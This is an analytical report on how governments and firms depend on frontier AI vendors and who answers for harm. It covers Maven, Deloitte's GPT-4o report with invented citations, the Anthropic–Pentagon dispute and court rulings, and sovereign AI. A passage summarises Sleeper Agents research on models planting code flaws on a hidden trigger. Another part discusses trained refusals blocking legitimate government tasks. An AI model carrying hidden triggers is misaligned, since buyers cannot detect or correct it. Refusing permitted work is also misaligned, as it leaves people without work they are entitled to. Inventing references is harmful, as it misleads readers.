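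The operators differ most in what they promise once the system is built. Amazon says the customer's engineers move "from observers to co-builders to autonomous operators" and keep the documentation, although CIO Dive reports that Amazon wants its AI agents to keep running in the customer's business long term. Anthropic and its partners set up their venture to "design, build, and maintain" systems. Microsoft advertises AI "built and run within your business", with a stage for operating and optimising it. OpenAI promises systems that improve as new models arrive and does not describe a handover to the customer.

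### Why a buyer might sensibly hand over the work

Very few organisations could hire these people themselves. Anthropic and its partners say the necessary expertise is scarce "even among the world's most sophisticated organizations". They are selling that expertise, but rising wages for forward-deployed engineers suggest they are right. The benefits office may need a first-rate engineer for three months and then for a few days after each update. Sharing one with other offices makes more sense than competing with banks for a permanent employee who would be idle much of the year.

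A team that has done the job many times also knows the usual mistakes. It would probably have separated Replit's test and live data, or insisted that PocketOS keep a recent backup somewhere else. Officials who had bought AI told GAO that the vendor's service mattered more to them than the algorithm. Fnac's experience fits that view, since its trouble with serial numbers ended only when a developer helped.

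Some evidence suggests that outside help gets systems into use. Mint cites a 2025 MIT report in which 95 percent of companies had seen no return on their AI investments, mostly because of how they had implemented them. The same report found that partnerships with outside firms reached deployment about twice as often as systems that companies built alone. It relied largely on interviews and a small survey. Companies that build their own systems may also be attempting something harder, and a system that reaches deployment isn't necessarily safe.

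The developer also learns how its model fails, because its engineers can watch it do a real office's work. The Decoder's *Microsoft launches $2.5 billion "Frontier Company" to embed 6,000 AI engineers* reports that, according to the Deployment Company's chief technology officer, on-site work exposes weaknesses in the models and feeds improvements back into research. This may be the fastest way for anyone to find rare faults.

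### What the operator gains and takes away

An operator that also sells the model earns more when the buyer uses it more. Emma Rowand, an analyst at an investment firm, told Barron's that the developers are "building land-grab vehicles, and the land is operational dependency". A consultancy's technology chief used the phrase "commercial weapon" in ITPro's *Forward deployed engineers are big tech’s latest gambit to drive AI adoption*, but he also praised the training and documents that the engineers leave behind. The OpenAI and Anthropic ventures deploy only their own company's models, so their engineers have no reason to point out that a rival's cheaper model would be good enough for housing letters. Microsoft offers a choice of models, but on its own platform.

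The engineers also learn how the office works in practice, including which rent table is wrong and which rule caseworkers quietly ignore because it contradicts another. The office loses this knowledge when they leave unless someone has written it down, and the operator may use part of it in its next product. *The new hot job in AI* (Albergotti, 2025) describes this as the business plan, with companies using what they learn inside customers' organizations to improve their products and get ahead of competitors. Microsoft promises not to train models on customers' data in ways that erode those customers' advantage. This protects trade secrets but doesn't pass on to customers what the engineers learned.

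Amazon stores the knowledge in software so that nothing depends on people who might leave. Its engineers build a map of the customer's data and rules for AI agents to consult. This is better than losing the knowledge, but if only agents read the map, the customer may have no one who notices when it is wrong. The map also sits in an Amazon account, which makes leaving Amazon harder.

### Why buying expertise takes expertise

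In *Sharing Power* (1993), a book about American government contracting, the political scientist Donald Kettl argued that a government that contracts work out still has to know what it wants to buy, who can supply it, and what it has received. He called a government that can do this a smart buyer. His cases included the clean-up of toxic waste sites, where the Environmental Protection Agency relied so heavily on contractors that it struggled to supervise them. He argued that governments need this ability most where markets work worst, for instance where there are few sellers and nobody can easily judge the product, as is the case with frontier AI.

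A buyer may not gain much expertise by watching its contractor. In a 1990 paper, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it, which they called absorptive capacity, depends mostly on what the firm already knows. For example, someone who has restored a database from a backup will learn far more from watching an engineer set up a backup for an agent than someone who has never heard of one. Using data on more than 1,700 business units of American manufacturers, Cohen and Levinthal found that firms generally did more research of their own where useful outside knowledge was harder to learn. In their account, in-house research produces discoveries and also helps a firm understand other people's.

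Hiring a single expert to deal with the contractor achieves little if no one else in the buyer's organisation can understand what the expert reports. A firm that stops learning in a fast-moving field may also never catch up, because it no longer recognises which developments matter. An office that lets an operator handle every update for three years will have missed several generations of models and will find it harder each year to take the work back.

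The evidence that outsourcing erodes public servants' skills is weaker than its critics suggest. Theodore Agnew, then a minister in the UK's Cabinet Office, gave an insider's judgement in a leaked 2020 letter, complaining that relying on consultants "infantilises the civil service" by depriving able officials of the most interesting work. In a 2019 study, Ian Kirkpatrick and colleagues followed 120 English hospital trusts over four years and found that higher spending on management consultants was associated with lower efficiency. But efficiency is not a direct measure of staff skill, and a hospital may hire consultants because it is already in trouble. Outsourcing could plausibly erode skills, since people lose abilities they don't practise, but nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI.

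### Maven

The Pentagon is becoming good at using Maven, but it still needs a company to run the system. It started Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google worked on it but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after thousands of employees protested. Palantir later became the main software supplier. Its Maven Smart System puts imagery and other intelligence on one screen and helps officers choose targets and pass them on. The Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024, and the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion a year later.

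Maven began badly by Kettl's standard because its requirements were too vague to hold vendors to. But its officials used small trial contracts, which is how a buyer finds out who can supply what it wants.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps went further, using the software in a series of live exercises while the companies' engineers changed it in response to soldiers' complaints. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, who described the exercises in 2024, reported that about 20 people could now do targeting work comparable to that of a cell of some 2,000 in the Iraq war. That comparison measures staffing and is little evidence of how often the targets are right. Still, the corps had the prior knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal say a learner needs, because its officers had spent careers on targeting and could tell an engineer exactly what was wrong with a screen.

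They learned how to specify and use the system. Nothing in this account suggests that the corps could maintain Palantir's software without Palantir. The Pentagon turned to other companies when Google left, but replacing Palantir today would mean retraining tens of thousands of users. A buyer can gain much of the expertise it needs to evaluate a system in this way and still lack the expertise to operate it, and that gap widens with every new user.

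### Deloitte in Australia

In the second case, the contractor used AI to do analysis for the buyer, and neither checked the result properly. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and the department published the report in July 2025.

Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on health and welfare law, found the errors. The report cited a nonexistent book by a law professor he knew of, on a subject outside her field. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Rudge told journalists, and the *Australian Financial Review* published the story in August. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.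 Deloitte didn't say outright that the model had invented the references, but language models are well known for doing so.

The department maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood. Rudge thought that no one could trust recommendations built on such a method. Either way, the department did not know what it had received, so it failed to answer Kettl's last question. It still had access to the technology, because Deloitte had run the model through a tool that the department itself licensed and hosted.

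The department could have caught this without any knowledge of AI. If one reference in ten is invented, a junior official who looks up 20 at random has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one invented reference. The department may have assumed that Deloitte had checked the references, since that was part of what it was paying for.

Rudge could find the errors only because the department had published the report. Most of a proxy operator's output goes to a single applicant, patient or manager, and no outside expert will read it.

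### When competence passes to the buyer

If Cohen and Levinthal are right, the buyer first needs to have someone in place who can learn from the engineers when they arrive. For the benefits office, this means at least one person who can program and manage accounts, and a caseworker with time set aside for the project. Those people then have to do the work themselves, with the engineers correcting them. Amazon's progression from observer to operator is sensible, but Amazon expects to hand back a self-sufficient team within weeks. Staff can learn to follow instructions in that time, but probably not how to handle faults the instructions don't cover.

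The buyer should also keep the test cases and the credentials from the start, so that its staff have practice grading replies and issuing keys before the operator leaves. Contracts can require training and documents, but a rehearsal shows whether these have worked. Before the final payment, the buyer's staff could move the system to a new version of the model, repeat the evaluation and restore a backup, with the operator's engineers present but not helping.

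The buyer also has to keep the people it trains, and the training makes them more attractive to other employers. If each trained employee has a 25 percent chance of leaving each year, an office with one such person has a 44 percent chance of losing that person within two years. With two people, the chance of losing both is 19 percent.

There is little evidence that competence passes to the buyer. Amazon says its customers end up self-sufficient but gives no figures on how many still run their systems alone a year later. Forrester's best example is Uber, which sent 30 of its own engineers into its finance, legal and HR departments for two weeks at a time and cut the time needed to produce one financial report from two days to ten minutes. Uber already employed those engineers, so its success is weak evidence of what buyers without them can do.

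The British government may provide the most useful test of whether a buyer can learn to run a system without the vendor. Anthropic is helping to build an assistant for job seekers on the government's website, and its engineers work beside civil servants and developers at the Government Digital Service "with the goal of ensuring the UK government can independently maintain the system". The Digital Service has its own software developers, so it starts with knowledge that most buyers lack. If it still needs Anthropic's engineers after a few model updates, a benefits office is very unlikely to manage without them.

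Smaller public bodies may be able to borrow engineers from larger ones. In November 2026 the UK government announced that some of its own AI engineers would build job-guidance tools with the Liverpool City Region (Cabinet Office, *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work*, 2026). These engineers earn nothing from heavier use of a model, which removes one of the main objections to using a vendor's team. Liverpool will still need people who can run the tools after the engineers leave.

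## What control does a developer keep over a state or company that depends on its model?

Even a buyer with good engineers of its own usually runs a model that another company trained. That company can influence what the system does through the contract and the model's training, and through its power to change the model or stop supplying it. How much of this influence lasts depends on whose computers run the model:

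| Means of control | How it works | When the model runs on the buyer's own network |
|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | The contract forbids certain uses | Still binding, but the developer can't see a breach |
| Trained refusals | Training makes the model decline certain requests | Survive, because they are part of the weights |
| Safeguards run by the developer | Classifiers screen requests and block some of them | Gone, unless the buyer agrees to run them |
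| Updates | The developer decides what the next version does and when to retire the old one | The buyer decides when to install a version, but not what it does |
| Tiers of access | The developer keeps some models or features for customers it approves | Apply to each new model, but not to copies the buyer already has |
| Suspension and withdrawal | The developer closes an account or stops serving a model | Installed copies keep running, but the developer can refuse support and new versions |

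A developer can enforce its usage terms most easily when it hosts the model, because it can look for breaches and close the account. Terms can also differ between customers. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the Department of War were looser than its commercial ones, and by January 2026 they permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

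A model learns its refusals from examples that mark the limit only roughly, so it may refuse legitimate requests close to that limit. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention probably had this problem with the commercial version of Claude. A buyer that holds the weights can try to remove the refusals with further training, but this takes skill and can have side effects. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that even fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safety training.

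Anthropic trains a new model to replace the old one because it cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. A buyer with its own copy can refuse the replacement, but it then keeps the old model's weaknesses while others, including its adversaries, move on to better models. On a closed network, the developer therefore keeps some control through what it puts in the next version, though this works slowly.

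### Graded and interrupted access

Some developers reserve their strongest models, or certain features, for customers they approve. Anthropic briefed senior US officials before announcing in April 2026 that it would deploy its Mythos model for defensive cyber-security work, and it later gave government partners access. OpenAI sells a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced requests about cyber-attacks. In September it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to admit more.

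The developer has a good reason to restrict access to the full version, since a model that can find the weak points in a bank's systems can also help someone rob it. But a bank without access can't test what the full version could do to its own systems, so it has to rely on the developer's judgement of who should have access.

In June, a US government order took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for reasons unrelated to the customers' conduct. A foreign buyer therefore depends on both the developer and the developer's government, but has a contract only with the developer.

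A developer can also end a customer's access because the customer has changed owners. After SpaceX bought Cursor, the maker of the programming tool that PocketOS had used, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. SpaceX's AI business makes Grok, a rival to ChatGPT. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, 76 days after the announcement. A competent team could test another model in that time, but a firm that used OpenAI's models through Cursor may have had no contract with OpenAI and no say in the decision.

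### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A fierce dispute in 2026 concerned Anthropic's usage terms. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the defence department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

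In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put a similar clause in all its contracts to buy AI. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

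Amodei doubted that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous killing, and he argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic also offered to allow exceptions, but officials would have had to call the company in real time to request one. A military commander would understandably object to that requirement.

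At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what national security requires, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

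Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told the military's contractors to end all business with Anthropic. But he expected the company to keep serving the department for up to six months.

The department could have ended the relationship through ordinary purchasing rules, as Notice & Comment points out. Instead, on 3 March Hegseth invoked 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers the department's national security systems, and 41 U.S.C. 4713, which comes from a rarely used 2018 supply chain act. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

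Other buyers lost access within hours because of the government's dispute with Anthropic, although they had no dispute with the company themselves. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on the platform it runs for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked it. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". According to Mondaq, contractors had to certify that they weren't using Claude, rebuild internal tools and remove it from their work on proposals, code and documents.

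The department had a serious argument, because an elected government, unlike a company, answers to courts and voters for how it fights. A usage term can also prove ambiguous at a bad moment. The appeals court later noted a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation that was already under way, though Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. If every vendor added its own prohibitions, officers would need to know which model they were using to know what they could ask it to do.

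Anthropic also had a serious argument. It knew more than the department about how Claude fails, and officials had praised the model during the two years that Anthropic's two restrictions had been in force. A company may also decline to sell its product for a purpose it considers wrong. The department had other vendors, and both sides could have had most of what they wanted if it had bought from one of them.

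### What the two courts decided

Anthropic challenged the designations on 9 March in two courts, because a challenge under the 2018 act goes straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The courts reached opposite results:

| | US District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date and judges | 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin | 25 September 2026, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting |
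| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| The department's fear | Rested on a misunderstanding of the technology | Reasonable |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | The department acted over a contract term it considered essential |
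| Chance to respond | None before the government acted | Prompt notice and a fair chance |
| Result | The designation and the wider bans were unlawful | The department's exclusion of Anthropic stands |

Michael had written the risk assessment himself while he was negotiating with Anthropic. His memorandum warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a battle, and that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. Neither could happen to the copies the department was using, because Anthropic had no access to them. Lin found that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if anyone had asked. By the summer the government had stopped defending this part of the assessment.

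The government argued that Anthropic might plant a fault in the next version of Claude. Lin replied that the department and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before anyone uses it. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with earlier baselines and with what people would say. Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests. The government offered no evidence that they would miss a planted fault.

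That may settle the legal question, but research suggests that a careful developer could hide a fault from these tests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong, however many prompts they tried. The department could verify that Anthropic had no access to its running copies and measure how well Claude did on the tasks it tested, but it could not rule out hidden faults in a new model.

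But the same is true of models from OpenAI and Google. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. In Lin's view, only Anthropic's questions and its public explanation of its refusal set it apart from other vendors, and neither is evidence that it would turn to sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on Claude's behavior, which is easier to observe. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block tasks the department considered necessary and the contract allowed. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended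 "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because she had applied a different law.

The judges had shown their concerns at the hearing in May. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Taken alone, this argument would justify excluding every frontier developer. Henderson was critical of Hegseth's decision at the same hearing and later dissented, apparently because she thought Anthropic did not meet the act's definition of a risk. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that it did,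 which would have been a reason to join the majority.)

The majority's fear is partly reasonable, because a model trained to avoid one kind of task may also refuse a legitimate task that resembles it, and no test covers every situation an army might face. That is a good reason to prefer a vendor with fewer restrictions, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic would secretly tamper with its model. Announced restrictions are also the easiest to test for, since the buyer knows which requests to try.

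Both rulings were in force in November 2026. The department may keep removing Claude and may bar contractors from using it on its work, but the ruling in the department's favour doesn't stop other agencies from using Claude. After Lin's decision, Mondaq advised contractors that they could return to Claude, but within about four weeks that advice was out of date for defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

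The department is still subject to developer control after changing vendors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The department may well find OpenAI's limits more acceptable, but OpenAI is better able to enforce them than Anthropic was to enforce its own, because OpenAI runs the safeguards itself.

### States that buy from abroad

The US government can at least summon the developer to a meeting and threaten it with American law. Most states can't, and many have begun to look for "sovereign AI". Governments generally use the term to mean AI that they control themselves, but vendors apply it to products that offer much less control.

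OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. Under this programme, the company offers to help governments build data centres on their own territory and to adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs, in coordination with the US government. The first deal was with the United Arab Emirates, for a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle operate it. The Emirates also committed to investing in AI infrastructure in the United States.

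A German arrangement gives more of the work to a local company. In September 2025, OpenAI and the software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, which is meant to bring OpenAI's models to public employees. It uses Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that runs Microsoft's cloud technology in German data centres. German staff therefore handle daily operations and German law applies to the data centres, but the model and the cloud software come from American companies.

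These deals can keep data in the country, and a government with a large cluster nearby is less likely to run short of computing power, but they don't necessarily give the buyer control. The order that took Fable 5 offline applied to foreigners everywhere. Under a similar order, it would hardly matter that the computers were in Abu Dhabi if an American company operated them. A fully disconnected installation, such as the one Google sells, would keep running but wouldn't receive new versions.

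Storing data locally doesn't fully protect it from US authorities. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, they can require American companies to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never give French citizens' data to US authorities without France's agreement. A local operator with its own encryption keys reduces this risk, but the government then needs people who can manage the keys.

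Running a model in a local data centre does not help a ministry judge it. What the model refuses to do, and how well it understands the country's language and law, still come from training that someone else did. The ministry has to test these as any other buyer would.

### Ways out, and the skills they take

A buyer can reduce its dependence by using several vendors. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a foreign ministry's vendor has a 5 percent chance each year of cutting it off for the vendor's own reasons, and there is a separate 2 percent chance that the US government cuts foreign buyers off from all American developers. With one American vendor, the ministry has about a 6.9 percent chance of losing access in a given year. With two, the chance of losing both is about 2.2 percent, and with three, the chance of losing all of them is 2.0 percent. A third American vendor therefore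 adds almost no protection, and the ministry should look for a supplier in a different country instead.

Using a second vendor mostly requires skills that a careful buyer needs anyway, such as writing instructions and running evaluations, but it adds work. If each evaluation takes 250 hours of marking, evaluating two models that each change twice a year takes 1,000 hours, more than half of one person's working year. The buyer must also avoid tools that work with only one vendor. The Department of War, with its staff and its choice of suppliers, can manage this more easily than a benefits office.

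Open weights remove the developer's power to suspend the model, withdraw it or force an update, but they leave the buyer with a lot more to run. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. One copy nearly fills a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which has 1,128 gigabytes, so the buyer needs a second server in case the first fails. Someone must also be available at all hours to respond to a failure. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays.

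The buyer can avoid much of this by paying a cloud company to run the open weights. If the host raises its price or closes the account, the buyer can take the same weights to another host, which it can't do with a closed model. The buyer still has to check that the new host runs them faithfully. For organisations with a few technical staff, paying a host is probably the best compromise between convenience and independence.

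Open-weight models also generally lag behind the best closed models, and many of the strongest open ones now come from Chinese companies. A Western defence ministry that worries about hidden behaviour in Claude will worry more about it in a Chinese model. Running the model on its own network would keep the ministry's activity hidden from the developer, but would not help the ministry find out what the model was trained to do.

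A state can also train its own model. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They published the weights and documented the training data and methods, so outsiders can examine how training shaped the model's behaviour. Training a model requires more expertise than any other option. The state needs researchers who can prepare the data, manage a training run on thousands of chips and fix what goes wrong. Apertus is much smaller than the largest open models, and its makers trained it on chips from Nvidia, an American company.

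If Cohen and Levinthal are right that research helps an organisation understand other people's work, the Swiss team that trained a model will also be much better at judging the ones its government buys. A country that instead buys from a domestic company, as France can from Mistral, gets less of this benefit. The developer is subject to that country's law, which protects the country from foreign orders, but its ministries may know no more about the model than they would about an American one.

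The benefits office can get through an interruption without any of this. It can keep its test cases and instructions in a form that works with any model, and pay for a small account with a second vendor. Once a quarter, it can run a day's letters through that account and have caseworkers check every reply. It should also list every task and program that relies on the model, including AI features inside other products, before anyone orders it to stop using the model.

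## Who answers for harm when the buyer did not understand the system?

A wrong decision can hurt people who never chose the system. Suppose the benefits office's model drafts a letter that wrongly denies housing support to a family, a caseworker approves it, and the family loses its flat. People who ask who is responsible may want to know who did something wrong (blame), who must pay under the law (liability), or who can explain the decision.

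If the caseworker had misread the rule unaided, the caseworker would be at fault and could explain the mistake, and the office would pay. Once the office has bought a system, these responsibilities can be split between organizations. The office may have to compensate the family even though the fault lay in an integrator's document search, which fetched last year's rule. Perhaps only the integrator can discover that, and the family has no contract with it.

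An explanation has value even when the office pays for the harm. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) treats accountability as a relationship in which someone answers questions from a forum, such as a court, which judges the answers and can impose consequences. It builds on a proposal to keep records of the whole process, starting with the problem the algorithm was meant to solve. The office could keep much of this record without an engineer. It can write down why it bought the system, what it tested and who approved the letter, even if nobody can explain why the model produced that wording.

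### Too many people to blame, or the wrong one

In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that outsiders struggle to say who is morally responsible for it. In the case of the letter, a developer trained the model, an integrator built the search, a manager approved the purchase and a caseworker clicked a button. Thompson still wanted to judge each official by what they had contributed, and he accepted ignorance as an excuse only from someone who could not reasonably have known better.

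Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996 and added three more barriers to accountability. Engineers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), revisits these barriers and examines the new difficulties that machine learning creates. For example, if everyone knew when the benefits office bought a model that it was right 97 percent of the time, it is hard to call the other 3 percent a bug.

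Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can foresee and control what it does. When a machine learns its own rules, he argued, neither its maker nor its operator can do this well enough, so in some cases nobody can fairly be blamed. He called this the responsibility gap.

The office can't predict which letters will be wrong, but it can estimate how many will be, and whoever accepts that error rate can answer for it. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than it looks. Matthias's argument is stronger for faults that no reasonable test would have found.

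Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in 2023 that AI systems now come from chains of companies, each of which sees only a link or two in either direction, so the company that could prevent a harm may not know of it. Commercial secrecy can keep knowledge of risks from users, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that suppliers may also not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when their products interact. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers still know little about who depends on whom in practice.

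Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that they barely controlled. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

A fatal crash in 2018 partly fits her account. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside marked crossings, and that Uber had switched off the car's own emergency braking while the software drove. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's relatives. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She took the criminal blame, but she had been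 careless, and someone in a moral crumple zone can still be partly at fault.

Experiments support Elish's account too. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a human and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. People would probably also blame the caseworker who approved the letter more than the system, even though automation bias makes such approvals predictable.

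### The case for holding the buyer responsible

On the opposing view, the office is clearly to blame, because it knew that it did not understand the system and used it on people's housing anyway. The philosopher Holly Smith wrote in 1983 about "benighting acts", in which people fail to learn what they should know before they go on to do harm. A doctor who never reads about a drug's side effects is to blame for prescribing it to the wrong patient, even if she did not know of the danger at the time. By the same reasoning, the office did wrong when it bought and used a system that it could not judge.

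Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that ignorance is culpable only if it results from something the person knowingly did wrong. This view would excuse some buyers. A small council may not even know that its payroll vendor has added an AI feature, and another may have relied on a vendor's false test results. But it gives little excuse to a buyer that knows it lacks expertise and proceeds anyway, as most buyers without expertise do.

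A buyer is to blame for relying on a system without good grounds for trusting it, and understanding the system is only one way to get such grounds. Few hospital managers could explain how a scanner works, but nobody calls them reckless for buying one. They have good reasons to trust it because regulators have examined it, the hospital has physicists to call on, and scanners have a long record. A buyer of frontier AI seldom has comparable evidence or expert help for its own use of the system.

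Blaming the buyer does not excuse the vendor either, since one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes judging each party by its "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity", without reducing what the user owes. In the letter case, the integrator contributed the faulty search and could most easily have fixed it. The office controlled how it used the system and could have checked refusals more carefully than other letters. The integrator and the office both look blameworthy, and the caseworker much less so.

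### What courts have decided

Courts have mostly refused to accept a buyer's ignorance of a system as a defense. Houston's school district judged teachers partly by a score from the software company SAS, which estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results. SAS kept its method secret from the district and the teachers. The district admitted that scores could contain mistakes, but told teachers that correcting one score would require paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

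In 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, held that teachers who faced dismissal had no meaningful way to check their scores. He let them go to trial on the claim that this violated their constitutional right to a fair procedure, but dismissed their other claims, including that the scores were too irrational to use. He wrote that if a public body makes such decisions with an algorithm it cannot open to challenge, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", so SAS could keep its secrets. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. It lost the use of the product because it could not explain the scores, although nobody had proved any particular score wrong.

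The British Post Office did far more damage. From 1999 its branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a system that the Japanese technology company Fujitsu built and ran, and which was ordinary software, not AI. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the sub-postmasters, who ran the branches as independent businesses, responsible. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting, mostly in prosecutions the Post Office itself had brought.

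The Post Office relied on Fujitsu to tell the courts that Horizon worked. English courts presume that a computer is working correctly unless there is evidence that it isn't, and Fujitsu held the detailed records that might have contained that evidence. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had known of bugs and had not told the courts. The Post Office stopped using the witness, but for years it did not tell the people already convicted in its prosecutions about the advice.

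In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, finding that the Post Office had known of serious doubts about Horizon and had failed to investigate or disclose them. Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024. By July 2025 the public had paid over £1 billion in redress. Fujitsu, which had accepted in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute, had not yet committed to a sum.

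Sub-postmasters were an almost pure example of a moral crumple zone, since they had less power than anyone to inspect the system and suffered most when it failed. The Post Office could blame Fujitsu for some of its early ignorance, but after 2013 it could hardly claim not to know about the faults. Buyers of AI could repeat the Post Office's first mistake, which was to rely solely on the vendor to tell them whether the product worked. They may also find errors harder to reconstruct than Horizon's bugs, which engineers could trace in its code.

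In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers after his grandmother died. It told him that he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot linked to a page that contradicted this, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The British Columbia tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

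Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The tribunal did not need to know, because a customer could reasonably believe what he read on the airline's website, whoever had written the software. A small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply to the benefits office's letter.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

An American lawsuit tests whether the vendor is liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. He was rejected every time, often within minutes. Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent* that Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, on the theory that Workday was their agent. His lawyers can try to show that the tools disproportionately disadvantaged some groups, without having to prove that anyone meant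 to discriminate, so neither Workday nor an employer could escape liability just by saying it didn't know.

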